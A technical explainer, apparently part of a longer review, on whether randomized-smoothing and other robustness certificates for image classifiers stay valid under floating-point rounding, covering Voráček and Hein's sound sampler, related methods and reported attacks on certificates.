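Ordinary floating-point arithmetic isn't precise enough for the breakpoints, so Voráček and Hein compute them with SymPy, a mathematics library that can work to any number of digits. The computation took about four minutes on a single processor core in their timing test for CIFAR-10 and about six in the one for ImageNet.

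We can treat u as the first 64 binary digits of a random real number U between 0 and 1. Usually, all numbers that begin with these digits lead to the same offset. But if u equals a stored breakpoint, the exact breakpoint lies among those numbers, and the correct offset depends on digits that the program never drew. The program therefore discards the copy, which can make the count for A too low but never too high, so the lower bound on p remains valid.

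The same rule also applies to the far tails. Offsets more than about nine standard deviations below zero have probabilities too small to represent in 64 bits, so their breakpoints all round down to 0, and the program discards any copy for which it draws u = 0.

Discarding is extremely rare. Voráček and Hein calculate the risk for a table with 4080 breakpoints, which is just under 2¹². Each breakpoint makes at most one of the 2⁶⁴ integers ambiguous, so the probability of an ambiguous draw is at most 2⁻⁵². An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so 100,000 noisy copies require about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ draws, which is less than 2³⁴. The chance that even one of them is ambiguous is therefore at most

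2³⁴ × 2⁻⁵² = 2⁻¹⁸,

or about 4 in a million. For CIFAR-10 it is about 1 in 15 million.

The procedure would still be sound with 32-bit integers, but the probability of an ambiguous draw could be as high as 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The procedure could then lose about 13% of ImageNet copies, much like the simpler repair that rounds a noisy image computed in single precision.

The guarantee depends on random bits that behave like fair coin tosses. The procedure does not test the bits, so a tampered generator like the ones Dahiya and colleagues built would still distort the noise.

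### The counterexamples under the sound procedure

Voráček and Hein report that, for the one-line function F_a with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, the sound procedure certifies a radius of 0.6 around a, while the standard procedure certified 1.26. The point 0, which has the opposite label, is 0.82 from a, so it lies inside the standard radius but outside the sound one.

F_a labels some grid points 0. Floating-point noise added to the image a almost never produced those points, but the exact distribution does, so the lower bound on the share of noisy images labelled 1 falls to about 88%.

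The classifier M also no longer receives false certificates. At each position in an image, the noise now produces some values that fail M's test, so almost no noisy copy of a typical photograph matches the stored image. M's certified radii are therefore too small to include the perturbation that changed its prediction.

### Running time and reused noise

Because the offsets don't depend on the image, a program can draw them once and reuse them across a whole test set. Voráček and Hein timed several versions on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, using 100,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

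| Procedure | CIFAR-10, seconds per image | ImageNet, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.82 | 8.65 |
| Sound, each batch of noise used for all images before drawing the next | 9.87 | 8.67 |
| Sound, saved noise loaded again for each image | 10.47 | 12.36 |
| Sound, new noise for each image | 31.70 | 129 |

Drawing new noise takes about 22 extra seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 120 on ImageNet. Both come to 70 to 80 nanoseconds per colour value, so the time grows with image size and the number of copies. Voráček and Hein regard the slow sampling as an implementation issue. Their pseudocode checks the breakpoints one by one, while a binary search could find the right one among 4096 in 12 comparisons.

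The claim that soundness adds almost no overhead therefore depends on reusing the noise. The fastest version also requires all the images in advance, which suits a benchmark but not a system that certifies images as they arrive. Such a system could keep the noise in memory. With two bytes per value and the sample sizes in the table, the offsets would take up about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 3 gigabytes for ImageNet.

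Reusing noise also makes the failures of different certificates correlated, although their expected number stays the same. More than 30 failures among 10,000 images would be practically impossible with new noise for each image, but with shared noise, most runs might have no failures while a rare run has hundreds. In the most extreme case, all 10,000 certificates would fail together in one run out of a thousand. This matters to someone relying on a whole test result rather than a single certificate.

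### Using fewer samples

Most of the running time goes into evaluating the network. To reduce this time, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024), a later paper by one of the two authors, replaces the fixed number of samples with a rule for stopping early. Its methods apply to any form of smoothing that estimates p from samples, so they can be combined with the sound procedure.

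The rule tests whether an image is robust at a chosen radius r, which is the same as testing whether p exceeds the share Φ(r/σ). Ten samples may be enough to show that it doesn't, making the other 99,990 unnecessary. But a program can't recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every sample and stop as soon as the interval gives an answer, because each check adds another chance of error.

One of Voráček's solutions is to check only when the number of samples reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first check has a failure probability of α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12, and the check after 2ʲ samples α/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, so the program can stop at the first check where the interval lies entirely on one side of the required share, or continue past 100,000 samples if the answer is still unclear.

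Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is conservative because counts are whole numbers. For n unanimous samples, the ordinary bound solves pⁿ = α. Voráček's method draws a random number w between 0 and 1 and solves w·pⁿ = α instead. With w = ½ and 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The new bound fails with probability exactly α, and he proves that no other valid confidence interval is tighter. However, if w is below α, which happens once in a thousand runs, no value of p solves the equation, and a program that then took the bound to be 1 would report an infinite radius.

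### Inputs that lie between grid points

The shift property fails for an input such as 100.37, so a single table can't be used for every input. Voráček and Hein suggest computing separate probabilities for each coordinate of each input, which keeps the full radius but is slow. They also suggest rounding the noisy values to only two levels, which would require one integral per coordinate but give the network very coarse images.

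The faster option is to move the input x to the nearest grid point x′ and certify that instead. If the label is constant within r of x′, it is also constant within r − ‖x − x′‖ of x. With a grid spacing of 1/1000, no coordinate moves by more than 1/2000, so for the 3072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image

‖x − x′‖ ≤ √3072/2000 ≈ 0.028.

Voráček and Hein report 0.055 for this bound, which is twice what their formula gives. The usual loss would be smaller, about 0.016 if the inputs fall at random between grid points. A finer grid reduces the loss further but requires a longer table.

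The subtraction is enough if the deployed classifier can evaluate the smoothed label at any real input. If the classifier first moves every input to the grid, an attacked input can land up to 0.028 farther from x′, and the program must subtract this amount as well. The total is then 0.055, the figure Voráček and Hein report.

Image files don't have this problem, because an attacker who saves the altered picture as an ordinary file must also use the 256 levels. But a program that resizes a photograph must either round the result to those levels before certifying it or treat it as a real-valued input.

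### The discrete Gaussian

Differential privacy already had a normal-like distribution on the integers that computers can sample exactly. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* defines it by

P(X = a) = e^(−(a − μ)²/2σ²) / Z,

where μ is the centre and Z is the sum of the numerator over all integers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discrete Gaussian uses the height of the normal curve at each integer, while the discretized normal distribution uses the area around it. When σ is one grid step, the probability of the central value is 0.399 for the discrete Gaussian and 0.383 for the discretized normal. At σ = 63.75 steps, the two differ by about one part in 100,000.

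When used for privacy, the discrete Gaussian makes published answers slightly more accurate than a rounded normal does, because its variance is at most σ², while rounding adds about 1/12 to the variance. For whole-number answers, it also provably gives the same guarantee as continuous normal noise under concentrated differential privacy, a standard variant of differential privacy. The paper's sampler uses only random bits and exact arithmetic on integers and fractions, so it doesn't need a table or a rule for ambiguous draws.

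Randomized smoothing needs noise that fits a theorem for converting label shares into a radius, but the noise doesn't have to be as small as possible. The existing theorem applies to the discretized normal distribution because it is a rounded version of exact normal noise. The discrete Gaussian is not a rounded normal distribution, so using it for certificates requires a new proof.

### Smoothing with integers only

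Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) attempted such a proof in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*. They wanted to run smoothing on phones and other devices whose chips may support only integer arithmetic. Their method adds discrete Gaussian noise to a quantized image and runs a network with 8-bit weights. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the leak behind F_a can't occur.

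Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 seconds for the standard procedure with a floating-point network. On Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds. Certified accuracy was similar in most cases. At least part of the speedup comes from the smaller network rather than from the noise. Drawing the noise for one batch of small images took more than three minutes, so the noise used in training was drawn in advance and reused.

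Lin and colleagues considered rounding ordinary Gaussian noise but rejected it for two reasons. It requires floating-point operations, although a device could store the noise in advance, and the rounding adds an error that is hard to account for in a proof. Voráček and Hein's approach avoids the second problem because the proof does not have to account separately for a rounding step inside the base classifier.

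Voráček and Hein could not verify Lin and colleagues' proof. The proof follows the continuous argument, in which a half-space placed according to p contains exactly a fraction p of the noisy copies. On a grid, this fraction changes in jumps. If σ is one grid step, a discrete Gaussian value is at most 1 with probability 0.941 and at most 2 with probability 0.995. Every p between these numbers gives the same half-space, so the half-space's probability can't equal p in every case.

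This gap can produce a false certificate even in exact arithmetic. Suppose F adds up the noise on three colour values of a fixed image x. It returns A if the sum is at most 2, returns A 42% of the time if the sum is 3, and returns B otherwise. Around x, the share of A is 95%, and the formula in the proof gives a radius of 2 grid steps. Raising all three colour values by one step moves the image by √3 ≈ 1.73 steps and lowers the share of A to 48%, so the smoothed label changes inside the certified radius.

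The example depends on Voráček and Hein's reading of the radius, which uses the inverse of the discrete distribution. Lin and colleagues print their algorithm with the ordinary symbol Φ⁻¹. That formula would give a radius of about 1.6 steps and avoid the contradiction, but their proof doesn't cover it.

Voráček and Hein also object that the possible radii are too coarse. With σ equal to one grid step, the method can certify only whole numbers of steps, although a change of one step in each of two coordinates has length √2. An ordinary image has 255 steps between black and white, and on that grid the possible radii would be less than one intensity level apart for σ below 1. Both the overstatement and the coarseness would then probably be very small, but the method would still lack a valid proof.

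A device with only integer arithmetic could use Voráček and Hein's sampler instead. Once the table exists, drawing a noisy image takes only integer comparisons, additions and clipping, and the original theorem applies.

### Smoothing without random draws

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, remove the sampling, but for a different distance, the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all colour values. If each colour value ranges from 0 to 1, a radius of 4 permits absolute changes that add up to 4.

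Their method adds no noise to the image. For each colour value xᵢ, it picks a splitting point sᵢ at random between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of randomness. If sᵢ falls between 0 and 1, it divides that interval in two, and the method replaces xᵢ with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If sᵢ is above 1, the method replaces xᵢ with ½, which reveals nothing about it. (This is the version for λ ≥ ½.)

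Two colour values xᵢ and xᵢ′ lead to different outputs only if sᵢ falls between them, which has probability |xᵢ − xᵢ′|/2λ. The probability that two images differ anywhere after this step is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖x − x′‖₁/2λ, so no label's share can change by more than that. If the top label's share exceeds the runner-up's by d, the smoothed label is constant within an ℓ1 distance of λd.

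This argument doesn't require the splitting points to be independent. Levine and Feizi fix the differences between them and vary a single number, which determines all the points. For images with 255 steps, this number has 2λ × 255 possible values, so the program can run F on every case and calculate the shares exactly, which leaves the certificate with no failure probability. At the largest noise level they tested, this took about 3,100 runs of F instead of the usual 100,000, and the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 13.44 seconds to 0.41. Certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 4 was 36%, compared with 27% for the best earlier method.

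Levine and Feizi show that this shortcut fails for noise that a program adds to the image. Suppose an image has two colour values, 0.8 and 0.2, and the program adds the same random number to both. A classifier that checks whether the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4 always answers yes for this image and always answers no for an image with the values 0.6 and 0.4. The images are 0.4 apart, so at the example's noise level the share of yes answers should change by at most 0.4, but it changes from 1 to 0. As with F_a, no noisy copy of one image is also a noisy copy of the other, though here the cause is the shared noise rather than rounding.

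Splitting also avoids the rounding problem. On quantized data, the splitting points lie halfway between intensity levels, so a colour value is never close enough to one for rounding to change the result of comparing them. If two values lie on the same side, the program can pass F exactly the same number for both.

The method can't replace Gaussian smoothing for ℓ2 distances. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ1 radius of 4 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 4/√3072 ≈ 0.07, because an attacker can spread a small ℓ2 change over all 3072 values. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other norms. They mention a deterministic ℓ2 method from the same period, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of input values. It is therefore practical only if the network's first layers compress the image and have a known limit on how much they amplify changes.

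## Whether ordinarily trained classifiers receive false certificates

Voráček and Hein designed F_a and M to receive false certificates, so these examples do not show whether the networks that people actually certify have the same problem. Jin and colleagues reported successful attacks on an ordinarily trained network within its certified radii. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attacks, and they got almost identical results from the standard and sound procedures on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

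### The attack on a smoothed digit classifier

Jin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to distinguish handwritten 0s and 1s from the MNIST dataset. It labelled 99.95% of the validation images correctly. They smoothed it with noise levels from σ = 1 to σ = 7, although the pixel values only run from 0 to 1, and computed certificates for 2,115 images with α = 0.001, using either 100 or 10,000 noisy copies per image.

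The attack on each image had two stages:

1. The program looked for a change to the image that flips the label of the base classifier. A network of this type is linear within small regions, so the program can calculate which direction leads to the other label fastest. It took a small step in that direction, recalculated, and continued until the label changed or 15 minutes had passed.
2. The program made 1000 variants of this change. Each number in a variant was at most two floating-point steps from the original number. It added every variant to the image and asked the smoothed classifier for a label.

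The attack succeeded if at least one variant changed the label and was no longer than the certified radius. The table gives the number of successes among the images that had a certificate.

| Noise level | 100 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 5 of 2,111 (0.24%) | 1 of 2,115 (0.05%) |
| σ = 3 | 182 of 2,066 (8.81%) | 8 of 2,113 (0.38%) |
| σ = 5 | 273 of 1,606 (17.00%) | 54 of 2,109 (2.56%) |
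| σ = 7 | 220 of 1,042 (21.11%) | 99 of 2,066 (4.79%) |

The failure probability allows an average of about two false certificates among 2,115. The single success at σ = 1 with 10,000 copies is within this allowance, but the 220 successes at σ = 7 far exceed it. If all 220 were real, more than a fifth of the certificates at σ = 7 would be false.

### Votes that go wrong by chance

Voráček and Hein give no figures from their attempt to reproduce the attack, but they offer two possible explanations for its reported successes. Both concern how the attack determines the label of the altered image.

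The certificate for the original image is based on a confidence bound. For the altered image, however, Jin and colleagues took the most common label among the noisy copies, and a narrow lead may be due to sampling chance.

Suppose the base classifier returns the original label on 55% of all possible noisy copies of the altered image. Then the smoothed label has not changed, and the certificate is correct. But in a vote of 100 copies, the other label still wins about 13% of the time. It practically never wins in a vote of 10,000 copies, because the original label's count would have to be about ten standard deviations below its expected value.

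The original label would have to get at most 34 of 100 votes for us to conclude with the usual confidence that the label has changed, but 49 votes still counted as a success for the attack.

The other objection is that the attack tries many candidates and needs only one success. If the true share of the original label is 65%, a vote of 100 copies is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but the chance of at least one error over 1000 independent votes is about 52%. If the true share is 55%, at least one error is more likely than not after only five votes.

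The 1000 variants are also almost identical. At σ = 7, the noise is usually much larger than the pixel values, so adding it rounds away most of the differences between the variants. The second stage of the attack therefore comes close to repeating the same vote 1000 times and keeping any result that differs. The failure probability α applies only to computing the certificate, so it does not cover these extra votes.

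The effect of the sample size also suggests that many of the successes were luck. The success rate fell by a factor of between 4 and 23 when the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000. More copies enlarge the certified radius, so a larger sample should not have protected the certificates if rounding had made them false. Chance errors, however, would decline in this way. In 1000 votes of 100 copies each, there is about an even chance of at least one error when the true share is 65%. With 10,000 copies per vote, the true share has to be as low as 51.6% for the same chance of error.

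The rise in the success rate with σ is less informative, because rounding is only one possible cause. Larger noise makes rounding remove more digits from the pixel values, but it also makes the images harder to recognise and brings the label shares closer to ½, where the vote is more likely to be wrong. At σ = 7, fewer than half of the images received any certificate from 100 noisy copies.

None of this proves that all the successes were accidental. The published results give the number of successes but not the vote counts, so they do not show how many of the 99 successes at σ = 7 with 10,000 copies were won by a narrow margin. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that they did not study how the success rate relates to the probability that a smoothing certificate is sound. That version does not mention Voráček and Hein's objections, and it still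 describes the smoothed label as the winner of a vote. Voráček and Hein remark that if the attack does work, it is one more reason to use a sound procedure.

### How to confirm a false certificate

An attacker can avoid both objections by choosing one altered image and then drawing fresh noisy copies of it. With 10,000 fresh copies, the original label must get at most about 4,845 votes to establish a change at the 0.001 level. The attacker can instead test all 1000 candidates and divide the failure probability among them, which lowers the limit to about 4,760 votes for each.

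Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, met this standard for a different fault in smoothing. They examined a published CIFAR-10 classifier from AuditVotes, a system that discards every noisy copy on which the network is less than 90% confident. It then computes the label shares among the remaining copies and uses them in the ordinary radius formula.

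The smoothing theorem does not cover label shares among only the copies that the filter keeps. Suppose the filter keeps 10% of the noisy copies and the network labels 90% of those A. Then 9% of all the copies are both kept and labelled A. The theorem limits how fast that 9% can change as the image changes. It gives no such simple limit on the 90%, because the fraction that the filter keeps also changes.

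Khilji and colleagues chose 128 images before running the network and searched near each one for an image with a different label. Using fresh samples, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the certified radius, with a total error probability of at most 0.001 across all 128 images. The changes to these 12 images measured between 86% and 99% of the certified radius.

The filter caused these certificates to fail, and they would have failed in exact arithmetic too. The group of 128 was not meant to measure how often such failures occur. But the fault's effect on the reported results was large. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the unjustified formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, while a valid certificate for the same filtered classifier gave 32.0%. Confirming a false certificate on an ordinarily trained network is therefore feasible when the fault is large. A rounding fault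 would probably require a closer search, because it is likely to change such a network's label shares much less.

### Comparing standard and sound certificates

On ordinary networks, Voráček and Hein compared the certified accuracies of the standard and sound procedures on the same test images, but did not search for counterexamples. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

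They chose the networks arbitrarily from a public collection that other researchers had trained for smoothing. For CIFAR-10, the comparison used 110-layer networks (ResNet-110) and 500 test images. For ImageNet, it used 50-layer networks (ResNet-50) and 1000 test images. The table includes the largest difference for each group of networks listed.

| Networks and noisy copies per image | σ | Radius | Standard | Sound |
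|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 1 | 0 | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 1 | 2.0 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Other CIFAR-10 networks, 10,000 copies | 0.5 | 1.5 | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 0.5 | 1.25 | 33.7% | 33.1% |
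| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 1 | 2.0 | 21.1% | 21.0% |

For the CIFAR-10 networks with 100,000 copies, Voráček and Hein report certified accuracy above zero at 25 combinations of noise level and radius. The sound and standard procedures give the same certified accuracy at 17 of them. The sound procedure gives a higher figure at four and the standard one at the other four, and the largest gap is two images out of 500.

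The one-percentage-point gap in the table is five images and could be due to chance. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.5 is three standard deviations, close to the maximum that 10,000 copies can certify. An image is certified at that radius only if at most three of its 10,000 copies get a different label, so a single copy can decide whether the image counts. Two runs of the standard procedure with different noise would also disagree about a few such images.

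The comparison shows that switching to the sound procedure barely reduces certified accuracy on these networks. For F_a, floating-point noise raised the winning label's share from 88% to practically 100%, and for M it created nearly all of the certified radius. If rounding had inflated the tested networks' counts to a similar degree, the sound procedure would have certified far fewer images, so the comparison is also some evidence that rounding had no such effect here.

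### Why equal accuracy does not rule out false certificates

Both procedures run the network only on noisy copies of the test images. A certificate is false if the smoothed label changes at some other point within the radius, and neither procedure tests those other points. Equal certified accuracy also means only that the two procedures certified the same number of images, not necessarily the same ones.

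The procedures also certify slightly different classifiers. The sound one smooths F∘g instead of F, so its proofs do not apply to F. For an ordinary network the difference should hardly matter, because rounding moves each value by at most half an intensity level, far less than the noise usually does.

A modified network shows how much this comparison could miss. A developer could store the test images in an otherwise ordinary network and add a rule that replaces its usual label with the next one in the list whenever the input is neither a grid point nor a noisy copy of a stored image that floating-point arithmetic could produce.

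On a test image, the rule almost never applies under either procedure, because the standard procedure produces noisy copies that match the stored image and the sound procedure produces grid points. Both procedures therefore report nearly the same certified accuracy as they do for the unmodified network. But if 512 of the image's values change by one level each, at least 80% of the floating-point noisy copies at σ = 1 no longer match, as in the earlier experiment with G_a. The rule then applies to most of them and can change the smoothed label, so the standard certificate for F can be false even though the sound certificate for F∘g is true.

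An ordinary network has no such rule, and a rough calculation indicates how sensitive to the last digits it would have to be for a certificate to be false. Suppose the original label has a true share of 90% and gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes. The certified radius is then about 1.26σ, computed from a confidence bound slightly below the true share. The original label would therefore still have a 50.7% share at the edge of this radius under exact noise, even in the worst case of a flat decision boundary. To make the certificate false, rounding would have to change the label on about 0.7% of the noisy copies there, or fewer if it had also inflated the count around the original image.

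If a network's output changes smoothly, two pictures that differ by about 10⁻⁸ in each value should get different labels only if they are extremely close to the decision boundary. It seems unlikely that 0.7% of the noisy copies are that close. Rounding is therefore unlikely to cause false certificates in ordinary networks, but smoothing is supposed to give a guarantee without any assumption about the network. Voráček and Hein similarly note that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the standard procedure correct.

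### What recent papers claim for their certificates

Some recent papers on smoothing state their guarantees in purely statistical terms. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the label shares from the clean image, so that certifying a new image takes one run instead of up to 10,000. Because the predictions can be too high, they subtract a fixed amount from each one. They derive this amount by comparing predictions with ordinary sampled estimates on a separate set of images.

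The corrected prediction is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β covers sampling error in the estimates used for the correction and γ covers new images whose prediction is still too high after the correction. Neither term covers floating-point error. The estimates come from noisy copies, so if rounding distorts the label shares of those copies, it also distorts the correction, even though the program adds no noise when it certifies a new image.

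*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to avoid most of the noisy runs. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the image, which gives an approximate distribution of the network's outputs under noise. It then draws samples from a simpler distribution fitted to that one and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the resulting votes. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

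They describe the result as a formal robustness guarantee with a statistically valid lower bound, but they compute that bound from samples of the fitted distribution rather than from runs of the network on noisy images. The certificate therefore depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the network's true label shares. Any mismatch could easily be larger than the rounding error, and drawing more samples from the fitted distribution would not reduce it.

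In their September 2026 paper, Khilji and colleagues are more explicit about arithmetic. They note that their statistical guarantee treats the confidence bounds and the values of Φ⁻¹ as real numbers, although the program computes them with SciPy, an ordinary numerical library. They conclude that the guarantee does not by itself address "adversarial floating-point execution". For one experiment, they recomputed the radii from the vote counts with arithmetic that rounds in the safe direction, but they state that this does not validate the noise generation or the running of the model.

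Khilji and colleagues recommend validated routines for probabilities and for Φ⁻¹ to obtain a guarantee that holds in machine arithmetic, and they cite Voráček and Hein as the example to follow. Like interval arithmetic, these routines secure only the last step of certification, so they would not correct the false certificate for F_a.

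## Rounding inside the network, and how other certification methods compare

When a program runs the network on a noisy image, the computer rounds at almost every multiplication and addition. These errors can make a certificate false in most certification methods, but not in smoothing, because the theorem places no condition on the base classifier F. F can be the function that the machine actually computes, including its rounding errors, rather than the network that the weights describe in exact arithmetic.

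Suppose exact arithmetic would label a noisy copy "cat", but rounding in the last layer changes the label to "dog". The program is correct to count a vote for "dog", because the machine's version of F returns "dog" for that copy every time. Rounding may raise or lower the winning share, but the radius remains valid for the smoothed version of the network as the machine runs it, provided the noisy copies have the right distribution. Since F may be random, its rounding can even differ between calls, as long as the calls are independent.

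The network's layers receive only the noisy image, so their rounding errors depend on the original image only through the noisy one. Rounding while adding the noise is different, because it can reveal which image the noise was added to.

### Complete verifiers

A verifier that analyzes the weights lacks this protection. It tries to prove that every picture in a region around an image gets the same label, usually assuming that the network computes in exact arithmetic. A complete verifier either finds a proof or returns a counterexample. One such verifier, MIPVerify, translates the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints with some variables limited to whole numbers. A solver then looks for the point in the region where the correct class has the smallest lead over its rivals. If that lead is positive, MIPVerify reports the image as robust. When the lead is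 close to zero, rounding in the deployed network can reverse it. The solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its answer can be slightly wrong.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed how to design a network whose actual robustness differs from the robustness a complete verifier computes. Their networks contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

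Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did not need to tamper with the network. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and chose 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had certified. The certificates allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The attack had three steps:

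1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make it refuse.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the picture in the permitted region where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that picture at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per value, and keep any change that reduces the lead on the real machine.

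The third step works because tiny changes to the input make the accumulated rounding error jump almost at random. Jia and Rinard attacked five methods in the PyTorch library for computing a convolution, the main operation in image networks. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these, and the most resistant method accounted for 8.

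These successes show that MIPVerify is unsound, but they don't mean that a quarter of its certificates are false, because Step 1 moves each image to the point where the certificate has no margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, computes conservative bounds, so it sometimes fails to certify a robust image. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could make it issue a false certificate only with a network they had built for the purpose.

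Jin and colleagues adjusted the radius rather than the test images. For each MNIST image, they found a nearby image with a different label and measured the distance between the two. They then used a verifier to check whether the original image was robust up to exactly that distance, which a correct verifier should never certify.

| Verifier and network | Pictures with a different label | Wrongly certified |
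|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, two classes, one hidden unit | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, ten classes, weights forced to be positive | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.76%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, ten classes, normal training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.83%) |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary use because that network's weights were unconstrained. But Jin and colleagues computed the distances in floating-point arithmetic, so some of the pictures may actually lie slightly outside the certified radius. Their success rate on linear classifiers fell sharply when they required a guaranteed upper bound on the distance. They did not repeat the network experiments under this stricter rule, so 15.83% could be much too high.

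A round-number radius such as 0.3 will also rarely end exactly at the decision boundary. Neither experiment measures how often certifying images at such a radius would produce a false certificate.

### Lipschitz certificates

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant are easier to compute. The margin is the network's score for the top class minus its score for another class. If each margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, an image is robust up to radius ε when its margin over every other class exceeds Lε. L is usually larger than necessary, which leaves some slack that might absorb rounding errors.

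Voráček and Hein expected rounding to matter little here. These networks are designed to have small Lipschitz constants, so the layers should not magnify errors of around 10⁻⁸ much, and a program can track the errors as it runs the network.

Murray tested a certifier of this kind on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The false certificates he found on the unaltered networks had small radii, up to about two millionths in single precision and 0.009 in half precision. He then ran the networks in single precision and attacked the certified test images at the standard radii, using only pictures with the usual 256 intensities, and found no false certificates on any of the three networks.

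The result changed when Murray altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every unit of the last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to cancel the additions. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and it leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But single-precision numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the digits of a unit's original value, and the output layer adds similar errors. These errors remain after the large constant cancels, and they made the network's output deviate from the exact result by about a million times as much as before.

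The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered networks, which lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, he refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. His attack can miss counterexamples, so the true number of false certificates may be higher.

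If someone smoothed the altered MNIST network with the sound procedure, the certificate would be true for the network with its rounding errors, because the votes would come from that network and the procedure never relies on the exact-arithmetic version. The alteration might still reduce the accuracy or the certified radius.

Murray's repair subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. The certifier observes a computed margin m̂ at the image x and needs to know that the computed margin at any x′ within ε is positive. The argument takes three steps. The exact margin at x is at least m̂ − E₁, where E₁ bounds the rounding error at x. The exact margin at x′ is lower by at most Lε. The computed margin at x′ is lower again by at most E₂, which bounds the rounding error everywhere within the radius. The image is therefore robust if

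m̂ − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every other class.

The certifier finds E₁ and E₂ by working through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the largest possible error from the previous layer by the most that the current layer can amplify it, then adds the current layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. Murray proved the method correct in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is an ordinary Python program.

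The check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. The table gives the share of test inputs certified on ordinary networks. The last column is for a version that also runs the network in double precision before deployment and uses the measured differences to tighten the allowance.

| Task | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Sound check | Sound check with measurements |
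|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle physics data | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates because its inputs are large relative to their certified radii. The allowance for rounding grows with the norm of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. The norm of a CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times its certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class characters. The 62-class network has the same hidden layers but loses only about one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference. Much of the allowance is also a safety margin rather than real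 error, which is why the measurements recover about half of the loss.

Earlier sound verifiers certify fewer images. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a public verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network. In ERAN's single-precision mode, at most 0.02% of test images were both correctly classified and certified on four of the five image networks.

Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off computation of at most a few minutes. Sound smoothing took about ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics processor, but with a much deeper network. In half precision, Murray's allowance was so large that he could certify nothing. Smoothing can still certify a half-precision network in the usual way if the program draws the noisy image with the sound procedure, because a network that rounds heavily is still a valid F.

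### When the deployed function differs from the certified one

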